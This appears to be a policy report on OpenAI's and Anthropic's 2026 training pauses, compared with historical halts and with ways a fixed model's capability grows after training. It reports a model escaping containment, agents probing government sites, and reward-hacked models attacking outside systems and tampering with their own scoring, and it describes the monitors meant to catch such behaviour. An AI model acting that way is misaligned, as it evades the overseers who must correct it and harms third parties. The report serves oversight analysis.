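| April | Anthropic | Changes to reinforcement learning environments | About a month | A new review of every repaired environment |
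| July | OpenAI | Running advanced models with certain tools on research computers | Varied from job to job | Better isolation |
| July or August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Two weeks | Better isolation and wider monitoring |
| By 18 August | OpenAI | The largest planned reinforcement learning run | Not known | Evidence from smaller runs |
| Around August | Anthropic | Higher-risk reinforcement learning environments | Several weeks, longer for some | Automatic monitoring or a manual review |
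| 20–25 September | OpenAI | Training, testing and tool use with the most capable models | Until 1 October | A confirmed repair and more security tests |

### OpenAI after the July incident

Immediately after the July incident, OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models on its research computers in any job that let them execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It therefore halted a kind of inference first. OpenAI soon restored a more restricted way of running code, then reviewed the other jobs one by one to decide which could safely resume.

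On 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had "critical" cyber capabilities. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI's safety policy also required it to slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards. OpenAI paused any internal work on Astra that did not meet its stricter security requirements.

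On 18 August OpenAI disclosed that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, but it did not give the dates. It was still holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run, and many jobs involving Astra or cybersecurity remained on hold. Smaller training runs, other research and work on customer products continued, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*. OpenAI did not mention stopping pretraining, which comes before reinforcement learning.

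Each part of the halt had its own condition for restarting. OpenAI had to move Astra and cybersecurity jobs to more isolated computers before they could resume, and it moved safety research first. Before starting the largest run, it wanted to use smaller runs to study the models' behaviour, check its safeguards and gather more evidence that the models did what their developers intended. It did not publish a threshold for sufficient evidence, so the decision depended on its own judgement.

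OpenAI expanded its monitoring. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity as it produces each token and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and written reasoning. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes. If an alert suggests that a model has crossed a critical security boundary, staff have another 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the job.

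OpenAI estimated that this monitoring takes about 20 per cent as much computing power as the inference it covers, though the amount varies widely between jobs. It adds less than 20 per cent to the computing power needed for training, because training also includes the computation that updates a model's weights. The company said it would not pass the cost directly to customers, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

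The full cost of the pause is not public. Experts told Fortune that the computing needed to investigate the July incident had probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. This estimate excludes the delays to research, which OpenAI called large but did not quantify.

### The second OpenAI pause

After another incident on 20 September, OpenAI stopped a training run and then widened the halt. An automatic shutdown should have ended the run within minutes of the alarm, but it failed, and the run continued for about two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026).

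The wider halt covered all other training and evaluation of OpenAI's most capable models, and any inference in which those models used tools. Prokerala's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation that its safety case, the argument that the run was safe, had relied on controls that turned out to have a gap. OpenAI announced the halt on 25 September, hours after disclosing other incidents. The halt lasted between six and eleven days, a range that reflects uncertainty about when after 20 September OpenAI made the decision.

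OpenAI would restart training only after confirming that it had closed the gap and carrying out more red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. AsiaOne's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026) reports that the company expected to have to "hit pause" again as AI develops.

On 28 September, with the halt still in force, OpenAI proposed a more general rule. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on the most advanced models. OpenAI hoped these documents would eventually resemble the safety cases that aviation and nuclear power companies prepare, but admitted that AI models were harder to analyse as rigorously. It was still working on a framework to put the idea into practice.

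OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and internal inference three days later, on 1 October, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. The company made this public on 23 October in *Securing our frontier model training environment*. The most important change was that its most advanced models could no longer reach the live internet during training (Campbell, 2026, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*).

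Before restarting training, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and it fixed the flaws they found, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The company used its strongest models for this kind of testing. Unless it waited until October to use them, the halt on running those models with tools must have exempted security work.

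OpenAI itself judged whether it had met its conditions. In a trial review earlier in the year, two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, had found other weaknesses in its internal systems. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but by late October neither group had checked the repairs.

OpenAI has since said that it can stop research jobs much faster. On 18 November it published *Managing frontier AI risk*, an account of its safeguards from training to release. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026) reports that the company can now stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction, and that work stops automatically if monitors detect an internet connection. This addresses the failure of 20 September, provided the mechanism works when staff need it.

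### The run that OpenAI held back

It is unclear what became of the largest planned run. OpenAI decided not to resume training the model involved in the September incident and planned a new run with improvements to make the resulting model better behaved. That could be the run it had held back since August or a different one. In late October, Reuters reported that OpenAI had resumed training its most advanced models, without mentioning the delayed run. OpenAI released new models in November, but they may have come from other runs.

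This gap in the evidence is serious because the hold on that run may have been OpenAI's longest halt. If the run began when training resumed on 1 October, OpenAI had delayed it for at least six weeks. If it was still on hold in early December, the delay had passed three and a half months and would be a much better test of what a company gives up by not training its next model.

### Anthropic's April freeze

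Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause on its own in February 2026, but it began halting training that year well before the July incidents. Its concern was reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing the task and learns to look for similar shortcuts. In February, after noticing signs of this behaviour in a model called Mythos Preview, the company undid three days of reinforcement learning by returning to a saved version of the model. It changed the environments before continuing.

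By spring 2026, Anthropic's staff were creating training environments faster than they could check them. They had also found that some runs had accidentally trained on a model's written reasoning, which Anthropic tries to avoid because it could teach a model to hide what it is doing. In April the company therefore froze all changes to the environments it used for its main models. The freeze lasted about a month, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

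During the freeze, staff rebuilt the software behind the environments, and the people responsible for each environment tested and repaired it. They flagged more than 10 per cent of the environments for problems such as reward hacking, broken tasks and incorrect settings. Each of these had to be fixed and pass a new review before Anthropic put it back into use. The company did not say that it stopped training during that month, so the freeze is better described as a halt on adding new training material than as a training pause.

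An Anthropic experiment gives some reason to think the repairs mattered. The company deliberately trained a large model on 80 real environments that allowed reward hacking. In simulated security tests, the resulting model attacked systems outside its task and tampered with its own scoring. The same model misbehaved less before this training, as did several of Anthropic's public models. The result links flawed environments to reckless behaviour, but it does not show how much harm the April freeze prevented, because Anthropic chose only bad environments for the experiment. The company also admits that reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings and left faulty environments in use.

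In a separate security effort that began the same month, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams stopped work on most new features. Some researchers also moved temporarily from pretraining or reinforcement learning to safeguards. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old job, and most had done so by early summer. Customers could keep using Claude but had to wait longer for new features.

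### Anthropic's summer pause

After disclosing its own incidents on 30 July, Anthropic paused external cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models and briefly paused internal tests too. It also stopped training those models in higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks while it built a classifier to detect attempts to leave the environment. It had to design the classifier so that training would not reward the model for evading it.

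By 31 August, when Anthropic disclosed the pause, most reinforcement learning had resumed. Some high-risk environments still needed human review, and others needed a newer version of the classifier. Outside testers could start again once they agreed to precautions such as sealing off the test computers, stating clearly what a model may do and monitoring it as it works.

Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported on 19 August that Anthropic said its safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. Anthropic's own pause had probably begun by then, since it lasted several weeks and was largely over by 31 August. The statement may be compatible with the pause if Anthropic saw the pause as a routine precaution, but outsiders could not have known that both companies were holding back training at about the same time.

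### Why the halts covered internal use

Pausing only training would not have prevented the July incidents, because they happened during tests. A model whose weights are fixed can still do damage if it has tools, a goal and a way to reach other computers. So both companies also restricted how their own staff ran the models.

The models inside a laboratory can be more dangerous than the ones its customers use. OpenAI points out that models in development may not have finished their safety training. Anthropic deliberately removes some safeguards to measure what a model could do without them, whereas its generally released models have classifiers that block prohibited cyber activity. These differences made it reasonable to stop some research use while far more people kept using released models.

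Stopping tests, unlike stopping training, prevents developers from finding out what a model can do and whether their fixes have worked. OpenAI could not have met its own conditions for restarting without evaluating smaller models, and Anthropic needed to run its models to find weak points in the environments they ran in. A long pause that banned all risky internal inference would leave a company with little evidence about whether it could safely end the pause.

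### What customers could still use

Neither company withdrew a released model because of these halts. Programmers who used Claude in August could keep using it while Anthropic repaired the environments for its successors. Anthropic's customers did lose access to two models in June, but that was because of the White House directive on foreign users.

The companies also kept releasing new models. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September, the day after it disclosed its summer pause. OpenAI held its developer conference, DevDay, on 29 September, during its second halt.

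When reinforcement learning stops for two weeks, a company can still test and release a model that has already finished that stage. The pause affects users later, if at all, by delaying models that had not finished training. A rule that stopped only training would therefore let a laboratory keep improving its products for a while by releasing models it had already trained.

### A working pause or a brief repair

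Some people in the industry treated the halts as proof that laboratories could slow down. More than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies had recently signed a statement on pacing, and Roon, a commentator widely believed to be an OpenAI researcher, wondered whether the pauses were the statement's first success (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz also welcomed OpenAI's August pause, according to the technology site tbreak.

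The halts support a limited version of this claim. OpenAI could stop training and some internal inference while keeping ChatGPT running, and it could restart different kinds of work at different times. In September it stopped all training of its most capable models, which is close to what a training-only pause would require of a single company.

Sceptics thought the companies had given up very little. Axios noted that both were slowing or staging some of their work, but that "neither is stopping." Gina Neff, who studies the social effects of AI, called OpenAI's August announcement "safety by press release", according to tbreak. Both companies were reportedly preparing to sell shares to the public, and a reputation for caution could help them.

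Neff's criticism is too harsh about what the companies did inside their laboratories. OpenAI abandoned further training of the model involved in the September incident, and Anthropic took engineers off new products for months. A company that cared only about appearances could have done less. But outsiders know the scope and length of the halts almost entirely from the companies' own accounts, often given weeks later.

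As sceptics argue, these pauses are weak evidence of how a long one would go. Two weeks is too short to show whether customers would leave for a competitor or whether old models would become unsafe as people found new ways to misuse them. Products also hardly begin to need upkeep in that time. Some of the worst faults in American nuclear warheads went unnoticed through almost three years without tests.

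The halts also had a different purpose from the one many supporters of a pause have in mind. OpenAI and Anthropic stopped to make their training safer, and restarted once they thought they had. Someone who wants to limit how capable AI becomes would want training to stay stopped even if the computers were perfectly secure. The companies would then lose the prospect of a better model, which they kept throughout 2026. The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* argued that OpenAI's pause mattered, and might not last, because of commercial pressure.

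Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded an AI standards nonprofit, called the slowdowns a good first step. He told Nolan that the companies needed to slow down in a predictable, verifiable way, and that they still seemed to lack serious measures to prevent such incidents. In its August post, Anthropic similarly distinguished between a company putting safety ahead of its own speed and an industry agreeing on a common pace. The two laboratories' pauses in 2026 were all of the first kind.

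## What allowed use to continue during the halts

In all seven cases below, people kept using most of their existing systems. The cases differ in how well those systems kept working and how long the halt lasted.

| Case | Halted activity | What stayed in use | Upkeep | Displacement | Verification | Length and ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear tests, 1958–1961 | American, Soviet and British test explosions | Existing weapons, plus new US designs | Inspection, calculation and hydronuclear experiments, which missed some faults | Untested changes to warheads | Each government's own instruments | Almost three years; the Soviet Union resumed |
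| Nuclear tests since 1992 | Test explosions by the United States and other nuclear powers | Existing warheads | Stockpile stewardship | Fuzes, guidance and new yields | National and international sensors, weak at very low yields | 34 years; still in force |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–1975 | Two types of experiment | Other research; no products existed | Hardly any needed | Work with permitted kinds of DNA | None | Seven months; safety rules replaced it |
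| Gain-of-function research, 2014–2017 | New US funding for making three kinds of virus more dangerous | Virus collections, surveillance, vaccines | Some work needed exceptions | Research without live virus | NIH's reading of scientists' own reports | 38 months; project reviews replaced it |
| Battleships, 1922–1936 | Building new capital ships, with exceptions | Existing fleets | Repairs and limited rebuilding | Cruisers and aircraft carriers | Spies, newspapers and official notices | Almost 15 years; expired after Japan gave notice |
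| Swiss reactors since 2018 | Licences for new plants | Existing plants | Operators pay, using foreign parts and expertise | Solar power | Public licensing | Almost nine years; referendum in February 2027 |
| AI training, 2026 | Parts of reinforcement learning and internal use | Released chatbots | Hardly tested in so short a time | Release of models already trained | Mostly the companies' own accounts | Mostly days or weeks; the companies restarted |

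Because nobody lost an old system outright, the table cannot show what makes continued use fail completely. The partial failures are more informative, such as the American warheads that would not have worked properly and the mouse experiments that NIH had to exempt. Six conditions might explain why the failures were only partial, and why some halts lasted so much longer than others:

1. People can use the old system without the halted step.
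2. The old system meets its users' needs.
3. Upkeep has its own money and staff.
4. Few actors, or a single funder, control the halted activity.
5. Other parties can see a breach.
6. Exemptions or a right to withdraw keep the affected parties on board.

### What kept the old systems usable

Switzerland's ban on new nuclear plants never threatened the supply from the old ones, because existing reactors can generate electricity without new ones being built. The gain-of-function pause did interfere with existing work, because some tests of MERS drugs needed a virus that scientists could not make under the pause. NIH dealt with this by granting exceptions, and the pause still lasted three years. A halt can therefore last even if its rules block work that should continue, but only if someone has the authority to grant exceptions case by case.

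The people who draft a halt have some control over which uses it allows. In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, Scharre and Lamberth (2022) reviewed attempts to control weapons, from ancient prohibitions on poison to modern treaties, and found that flat bans usually hold better than rules that allow a weapon in some circumstances and forbid it in others. For example, countries have kept to the ban on lasers designed to blind people permanently, but early limits on submarine warfare and bombing collapsed once crews found them impractical in wartime.

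A halt can leave old weapons in service and still be a clear rule. The test ban prohibits one step, nuclear explosions, and is about as clear as a ban on poison gas. NIH's 2014 rule was less clear because it depended on predictions about each experiment, and officials were soon arguing about what it covered.

Scharre and Lamberth also conclude that a weapon's military value matters most in whether governments will restrain it, which is why governments have not given up nuclear weapons. Allowing continued use partly avoids this obstacle, because a government that stops testing gives up possible improvements but can keep the weapon it values.

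The two halts in nuclear testing provide the best evidence that upkeep needs its own money and staff. When testing stopped in 1958, the American laboratories had no programme to replace it, and they put the W47 and W52 into service with serious faults. Since 1992 they have had a large budget for such a programme and have never asked for a test. By 1992, however, they also had much better computers, records of more than 1,000 tests and designs they had known for years.

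Navies kept battleships in service for decades out of their ordinary budgets, which counts against the idea that continued use requires a special programme. Dockyards could check whether an old ship was sound without building a new one, whereas weapon designers had relied on test explosions to settle hard questions about old warheads. A special programme therefore seems necessary only where the halted activity used to supply knowledge that upkeep depends on. Britain did lose armour factories because of the naval halt, but this mainly hurt it when building resumed.

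### What made the halts last

The Swiss ban on new reactors is the best evidence that people accept a halt more easily while the old systems still meet their needs. Japan's departure from the naval treaties is harder to explain this way, because its battleships were no more obsolete than anyone else's. But its admirals measured their needs against the American fleet, so they could be dissatisfied with their navy's rank even if its ships worked well.

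Because NIH controls research money, it can do a great deal without a law or a treaty, at least among the laboratories it funds. Scharre and Lamberth likewise argue that control among governments is easier when fewer countries have to agree. But the test moratorium of 1958 involved only three countries and collapsed in under three years. By contrast, seven nuclear-armed countries have conducted no acknowledged test since 1998. A small group can start a halt more easily, but one departure can end it because each member matters so much.

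Small groups may also agree for reasons that outsiders resent. According to Cameron's *What History Can Teach* (2020), the United States and the Soviet Union used arms control partly to contain challenges to their joint dominance. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of what AI researchers have learned from nuclear history, cites a related warning that rivals will not see a proposal as fair if it locks in one country's lead. Japan made this kind of complaint about its 60 per cent ratio.

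The most developed theory of why breaches need to be visible comes from Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*. They model two rival states, one of which might secretly build up its arms. If the states have only their own intelligence to rely on, and if one ignores the discounting of future gains, a deal can hold when

[p + d(1 − p)] × S ≥ pG − k

p is the chance that a secret effort succeeds within one period, and d is the chance that the rival detects an effort that has not yet succeeded. S is what the two rivals together save by having a deal, G is what the cheat would gain from success, and k is the cost of trying. The left side is the most a cheat can expect to lose by being caught or by revealing its new weapon, and the right side is what it can expect to gain.

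Suppose S is 10, G is 50 and k is 1. If a secret effort has a 10 per cent chance of success in each period, the deal holds as long as the rival would detect at least a third of the unfinished efforts. If that chance doubles to 20 per cent, the rival has to detect about 88 per cent of them. Speed therefore matters as much as visibility. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) likewise says that an agreement to limit AI holds only while each country still has time to answer a secret advance.

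Battleships met this requirement easily. They took years to build, usually in the open, and American officials considered them "easy to count and difficult to hide". But governments would have needed inspections to check any limits on aircraft and armies, because factories could switch from civilian to military aircraft and conscription gave countries a reserve of trained men. France insisted on inspections, but Britain refused because inspectors would have seen how little war material it had in stock. The powers never agreed on any limits for aircraft or armies.

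Coe and Vaynman see this conflict between transparency and security as the main reason arms control is so rare. A government has to reveal enough to reassure its rival, but not so much that the rival can exploit what it learns. Negotiators occasionally find a way around the problem. Under the 1987 treaty that eliminated American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles, a sensor outside a factory could show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of other missiles made there.

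Their account of the naval treaties is a little too favourable. *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) describes the Washington treaty as the arms control agreement with the most compliance problems. It cites a historian who found that the United States missed most of Japan's violations and that domestic politics discouraged it from responding to the ones it knew about. One of the paper's examples, the *Yamato*, did not breach the treaty, because Japan began building it after the limits had expired. But Japanese and Italian cruisers did exceed their permitted size.

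The two accounts are mostly compatible. Navies could count each other's battleships but could not weigh their cruisers. The hidden breaches were also fairly small, which fits the model because a small breach brings a small gain. The same reasoning helps explain why the halt on nuclear testing has survived even though nobody can check its zero-yield limit from a distance. Even so, suspicion about very small tests was enough for an American president to order new tests.

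Scientists apparently kept to the recombinant DNA moratorium without any verification, which is the clearest evidence that visibility is not essential. But they were not military rivals and had little to gain from a secret result.

Exemptions and exits helped win over reluctant parties. The best example is Clinton's promise to consider withdrawing from the test ban treaty if a critical weapon failed. Helfer, in *Flexibility in International Agreements*, compares exit clauses to insurance. More countries join when they can leave, and they may promise more, but if leaving is too easy, they will leave whenever compliance becomes inconvenient. In a sample of 142 treaties he cites, 60 per cent had an exit clause, although more than half of the security agreements did not.

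The 1958 moratorium was the easiest halt to leave, and the Soviet Union left when the United States was much less ready to test. Japan gave two years' notice before leaving its naval treaty, so the other navies had time to prepare. An exit clause with a long notice period protects both the country that might leave and those that stay.

A fixed term can serve a similar purpose. Koremenos (2001) argues in *Loosening the Ties that Bind* that the less certain governments are about how an agreement will divide the gains, the more they will want to limit its length and renegotiate it later. The naval treaties fit this pattern. Their end date made the halt acceptable in 1922 and gave Japan a natural occasion to demand better terms in the 1930s.

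### When one condition undermines another

People could go on using the old systems mainly because upkeep was separate from the halted step and that step was clearly defined. How long a halt lasted depended more on whether a few actors had control, whether breaches were easy to see, and whether ways out of the halt were carefully limited. An old system that meets its users' needs helps both continued use and the halt's duration, since people are more willing to extend a halt when they give up little.

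Measures that make a halt easier to accept can also weaken it. NIH granted exceptions to almost half of the projects it had stopped. The Washington treaty let navies convert some warships into aircraft carriers, which helped to develop the type of ship that made battleships obsolete.

Some generous exemptions go unused. The US government conducted none of the 15 nuclear tests that a 1992 law allowed, perhaps because the exemption had an expiry date and strict conditions. According to Scharre and Lamberth, the drafters of the treaties on land mines and cluster munitions announced a complete ban and put the complicated exceptions into the definitions of the weapons. This keeps the public rule simple but makes the halt harder for outsiders to judge.

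Funding upkeep creates a similar problem because it also pays people who can improve the old systems, as they did with the new American fuzes. A smaller stewardship programme might have worried Russia less, but it would have given the laboratories a better argument for resuming tests.

A halt can target the wrong thing because governments tend to limit what they can count. Rivals then spend more on what is not counted. The first agreement from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, in 1972, froze the number of American and Soviet land-based missile launchers. It did little to stop either side from improving its missiles, and it allowed more launchers on submarines. A second agreement, in 1979, cut the number of launchers and bombers, but Downs and colleagues estimate that it allowed the total number of nuclear weapons to rise by 50 to 70 per cent.

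### Halts that the comparison leaves out

Seven well-known halts are a poor sample of all the occasions when people might have stopped a technology. They exclude proposals that governments rejected, such as limits on air forces between the world wars. Coe and Vaynman consider such failures the normal outcome. Comparing only halts that occurred therefore makes a halt between rivals look easier to arrange than it usually is.

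Matthijs Maas, who studies AI governance, argues in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022) that people remember dangerous weapons and failed treaties but forget technologies that nobody built. They also often assume that abandoned projects could never have worked. His examples include nuclear-powered aircraft, radiological weapons and a planned ten-gigaton bomb, about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. English investors ignored mechanised sawmills for centuries, partly because they wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them. Maas has collected about 160 possible cases of delay, restraint or abandonment, though many still need study.

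The two views conflict less than they seem to. Coe and Vaynman explain why rivals rarely agree to limit each other's arms, while many of Maas's cases are decisions that one government or company made alone because of cost, risk or a bureaucratic quarrel. His list is good evidence that technologies are not inevitable, but it offers much less evidence about how existing systems stay in use during a halt, because people abandoned many of these projects before anyone depended on the result.

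Maas also identifies features that seem to have helped past restraint, including a long and uncertain path to success with no profitable products along the way. He judges this feature and others to be absent or weaker in AI. Users may accept a halt more readily if they can keep existing products, but sales of those products also give developers money and a reason to build the next one.

Another bias comes from how governments choose their promises. Downs and colleagues compare a treaty to a school orchestra that has lost most of its rehearsals but may still make few mistakes, perhaps only because it now plays easier music. Governments may likewise keep their agreements because they rarely promise anything difficult. Much of the reduction in ozone-destroying chemicals, for example, came before the treaty requiring it took effect.

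In one model of a trade agreement between two countries with tariffs of 100 per cent, the threat of two rounds of retaliation is enough to sustain a 5 per cent tariff cut, but even the threat of permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 per cent. A long record of compliance with modest halts is therefore weak evidence of whether governments would keep to a demanding one.

The Swiss ban fits this criticism well, since nobody was building a reactor when it began. The Washington treaty does not, because it made governments scrap ships already under construction. The American halt on testing fits it partly, because the country already had more test data than anyone else, but the halt still stopped tests that the laboratories wanted.

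The conditions also tend to occur together, which makes it hard to tell which of them matter. The Biological Weapons Convention has never had a formal verification system, and *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) attributes this to the large number of governments and companies involved, the spread of research skills and the peaceful uses of the same technology. The number of actors and the difficulty of detecting a breach are therefore hardly separate explanations in that case. If each of the six conditions is either present or absent, there are 64 possible combinations, and seven cases can cover at most seven of them.

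The two nuclear halts are the closest thing to a controlled comparison, because they stopped the same activity in some of the same countries. But besides a funded programme for the old warheads, the second halt had better sensors and a treaty in prospect, and it began as the Cold War ended. Any of these differences could help explain why it has lasted about twelve times as long as the first.

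## Whether stopping AI training would stop AI capability from growing

AI easily meets the first of those conditions, that people can use the old system without the halted step, because a finished model runs without further training. The model's capability could still grow, though. American engineers made old warheads more effective with new fuzes and guidance, and programmers can similarly make a model more effective without changing its weights.

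### How a fixed model can do more

In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) surveyed post-training enhancements, which are ways of improving a model after its main training. To compare gains on different tests, they estimated how much more training computation it would have taken to reach the same score without the enhancement. A gain of five means that the improved model matches one trained with five times as much computation. For example, Toolformer, a small model that could use a calculator and a search engine, beat GPT-3 on tests of facts and arithmetic, although GPT-3 was trained with about 20 times as much computation. Most of the methods had a gain of more than five. Such gains are often narrower than those from more training, since a tool like a calculator helps with little besides arithmetic.

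The simplest method is to let a model reason for longer. Each token a language model writes becomes part of its input for the next one, so writing out intermediate steps can help it split a problem into parts and correct mistakes before it answers. In the 2023 survey, asking a model to think step by step improved results on many tests as much as using more than nine times the training computation would.

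A newer measurement comes from ARC Prize, a foundation that tests machine reasoning with puzzles. Its ARC-AGI-3 test consists of simple computer games with no stated rules or goal, and it scores players on how few moves they need compared with people. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 17.5 per cent at low reasoning effort and 62.7 per cent at the maximum. More effort did not always raise the score, since the model scored 35.2 per cent with reasoning effort set to none.

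A user can also have the model make many attempts and keep the best. Suppose a model solves one kind of programming problem one time in ten, and an automatic test can distinguish working programs from broken ones. The chance that at least one of n independent attempts works is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, which is 65 per cent for 10 attempts, 88 per cent for 20 and over 98 per cent for 40. Repeated attempts don't help with a problem the model can never solve, and they help much less when nobody can recognise a good answer.

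Zeng, Wang and colleagues selected modestly among scores in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. When Claude Opus 4.8 scored below 80 on a game, they reran the game with the stronger Claude Fable 5 and kept the higher score.

Most of the improvement came from the harness, the software around a model that determines what information it receives, which tools it can use and what it retains from earlier steps. The harness has the model write each game's rules as a small computer program, check the program against what has happened so far, and use it to plan the next moves. With this harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95 per cent on the public games, up from 13 per cent in the standard setup. NVIDIA raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30 to 100 per cent with its own agent system.

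Models can also make some of their own tools. When ARC Prize let GPT-6 Astra run code during a maze game with guards, the model wrote separate programs to find routes, handle combat and predict where the patrols would go.

Finally, several copies of a model can work as a team. One copy might plan a piece of software while others write the parts and another checks for errors. Davidson and colleagues put the gain from one agent program at more than ten on a coding test, but the program needed about 80 times as much computation to run. Teams tend to get more attempts and better tools than a single copy, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement comes from dividing the work.

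### The same model at 70 and 100 per cent

*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in November 2026 GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 per cent on ARC-AGI-3's standard setup and 100 per cent on one adapted to OpenAI's models. Its weights were the same both times, but it retained more information between moves in the adapted setup. The standard setup carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep. The adapted setup also carries over its private reasoning, and the software condenses the record when it grows too long.

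OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the two settings raised GPT-5.6 Sol from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent on the public games. It says that both were already used in ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The standard setup therefore understated what customers could already do, and the gain should not be read as growth that a training pause would fail to stop. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize defended the standard setup by saying that using one setup for every company makes comparisons fair.

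The result from Zeng and colleagues is better evidence of growth. On the same public games, their harness raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 38 per cent with OpenAI's own settings to 95 per cent. Users did not already have this improvement, and it required no further training of the model.

| Model | Standard setup | Developer's own memory features | Outside harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (public games) | 13.3% | 38.3% | 95.4% |
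| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – | 100% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% | – |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% | – |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% | – |

The 30.2 per cent figure comes from ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). Scores from the outside harnesses may overstate the models' ability somewhat, because anyone building a harness can study the public games first, and Zeng and colleagues chose the better of two scores for the games with the weakest results.

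One benchmark can show that a fixed model's measured capability depends heavily on the software around it, but not how much such software would help the model run an office or design a drug. ARC Prize says that its games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world. The games also suit a harness that works by trial and error, because every move immediately produces a result that can be used to test a theory.

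### Fine-tuning, distillation and user data

None of the methods described so far changes a model's weights, at least once the model has learned to use tools. Other methods change the weights slightly or create a new, smaller model, and policymakers would have to specify which of these a training-only pause covers.

PauseAI's proposal does not mention fine-tuning. Suppose a developer trained a model with 10²⁶ operations and wants to fine-tune it with another 10²⁴, or 1 per cent as many. If PauseAI's limit of 10²⁵ operations applies to each training run, the fine-tuning is well within it. If the limit applies to a model's total training computation, the model exceeded it before the fine-tuning began, and the developer may not adjust it at all. PauseAI's wording fits the second reading better, which closes a large loophole but also forbids small repairs.

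The loophole matters because training that uses little computation can achieve a lot. Davidson and colleagues found that fine-tuning typically used less than 1 per cent as much computation as the original training. For InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model fine-tuned on examples of people following instructions and on human preferences, it took about 0.3 per cent. InstructGPT followed instructions as well as a model trained with more than 3,900 times the computation, though it did no better on many other language tasks. Developers have since made reinforcement learning a much larger part of training, so these percentages are a poor guide to how much computation laboratories use after pretraining today.

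Distillation is training one model on another's output. A large model might write detailed explanations of thousands of problems, and a small model would learn to produce similar ones. The 2023 survey put the gain at about ten, for roughly 2.5 per cent of the training computation. Ordinary distillation brings a small model closer to its teacher, so it does not produce a model stronger than any before it, but it makes capability cheaper because the small model needs fewer chips. A rule that limited only computation would often allow this, but PauseAI would also forbid a small model if its makers expected it to surpass GPT-4.

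A pause should be stricter about a related technique, in which a model writes its own programming puzzles, attempts them many times and trains only on the solutions that pass an automatic check. After this training, the model needs few attempts to solve puzzles that previously took many, and the developer can repeat the process with harder ones. In the survey, one round used about 0.04 per cent as much compute as the original training. If a pause exempted this technique, laboratories could keep using gains from inference to improve a model's weights.

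During a pause on training, a company could still use customer data to improve a chatbot without changing its weights. The chatbot can save notes about a customer as text and read them at the start of the next conversation, and the company can study complaints and rewrite the model's instructions. Unless the pause also restricted data collection, the company could store years of conversations and train on them all once the pause ended.

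Model weights can also be changed without a training run. GPT-6 Astra edited about one weight in 6,000 in a small open model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, and raised its score on a mathematics test from 7.9 to 48.1 per cent. Novaknown's *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen Was a Fix* (2026) reports that the original model already scored between 44 and 52 per cent with its long reasoning mode switched off, because with the mode on it tended to repeat itself until it ran out of space. On a Google model that rarely had this problem, Astra's edits raised the score from 6.8 to at most 7.7 per cent. Direct editing so far offers little way around a halt, but if it improved, a limit on computation would not prevent it.

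Small contestants in ARC Prize's 2026 competition provide similar evidence. The winning score on ARC-AGI-2, an older set of visual puzzles, rose from 24 per cent to 91 per cent in a year. Competition entries run under strict limits on computing, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*. One entrant trained a model with only 76 million parameters from scratch and scored 36 per cent on the competition's public leaderboard. Work on this scale would fall far below any threshold meant for the largest laboratories.

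### Using old models to design new ones

During a halt, a laboratory's strongest models could still help develop their successors by writing training software, creating tasks for reinforcement learning and suggesting changes for researchers to test on small models below the limit. The first large run after the halt could combine these improvements, much as the Soviet Union had a large test series ready when it resumed nuclear testing in 1961.

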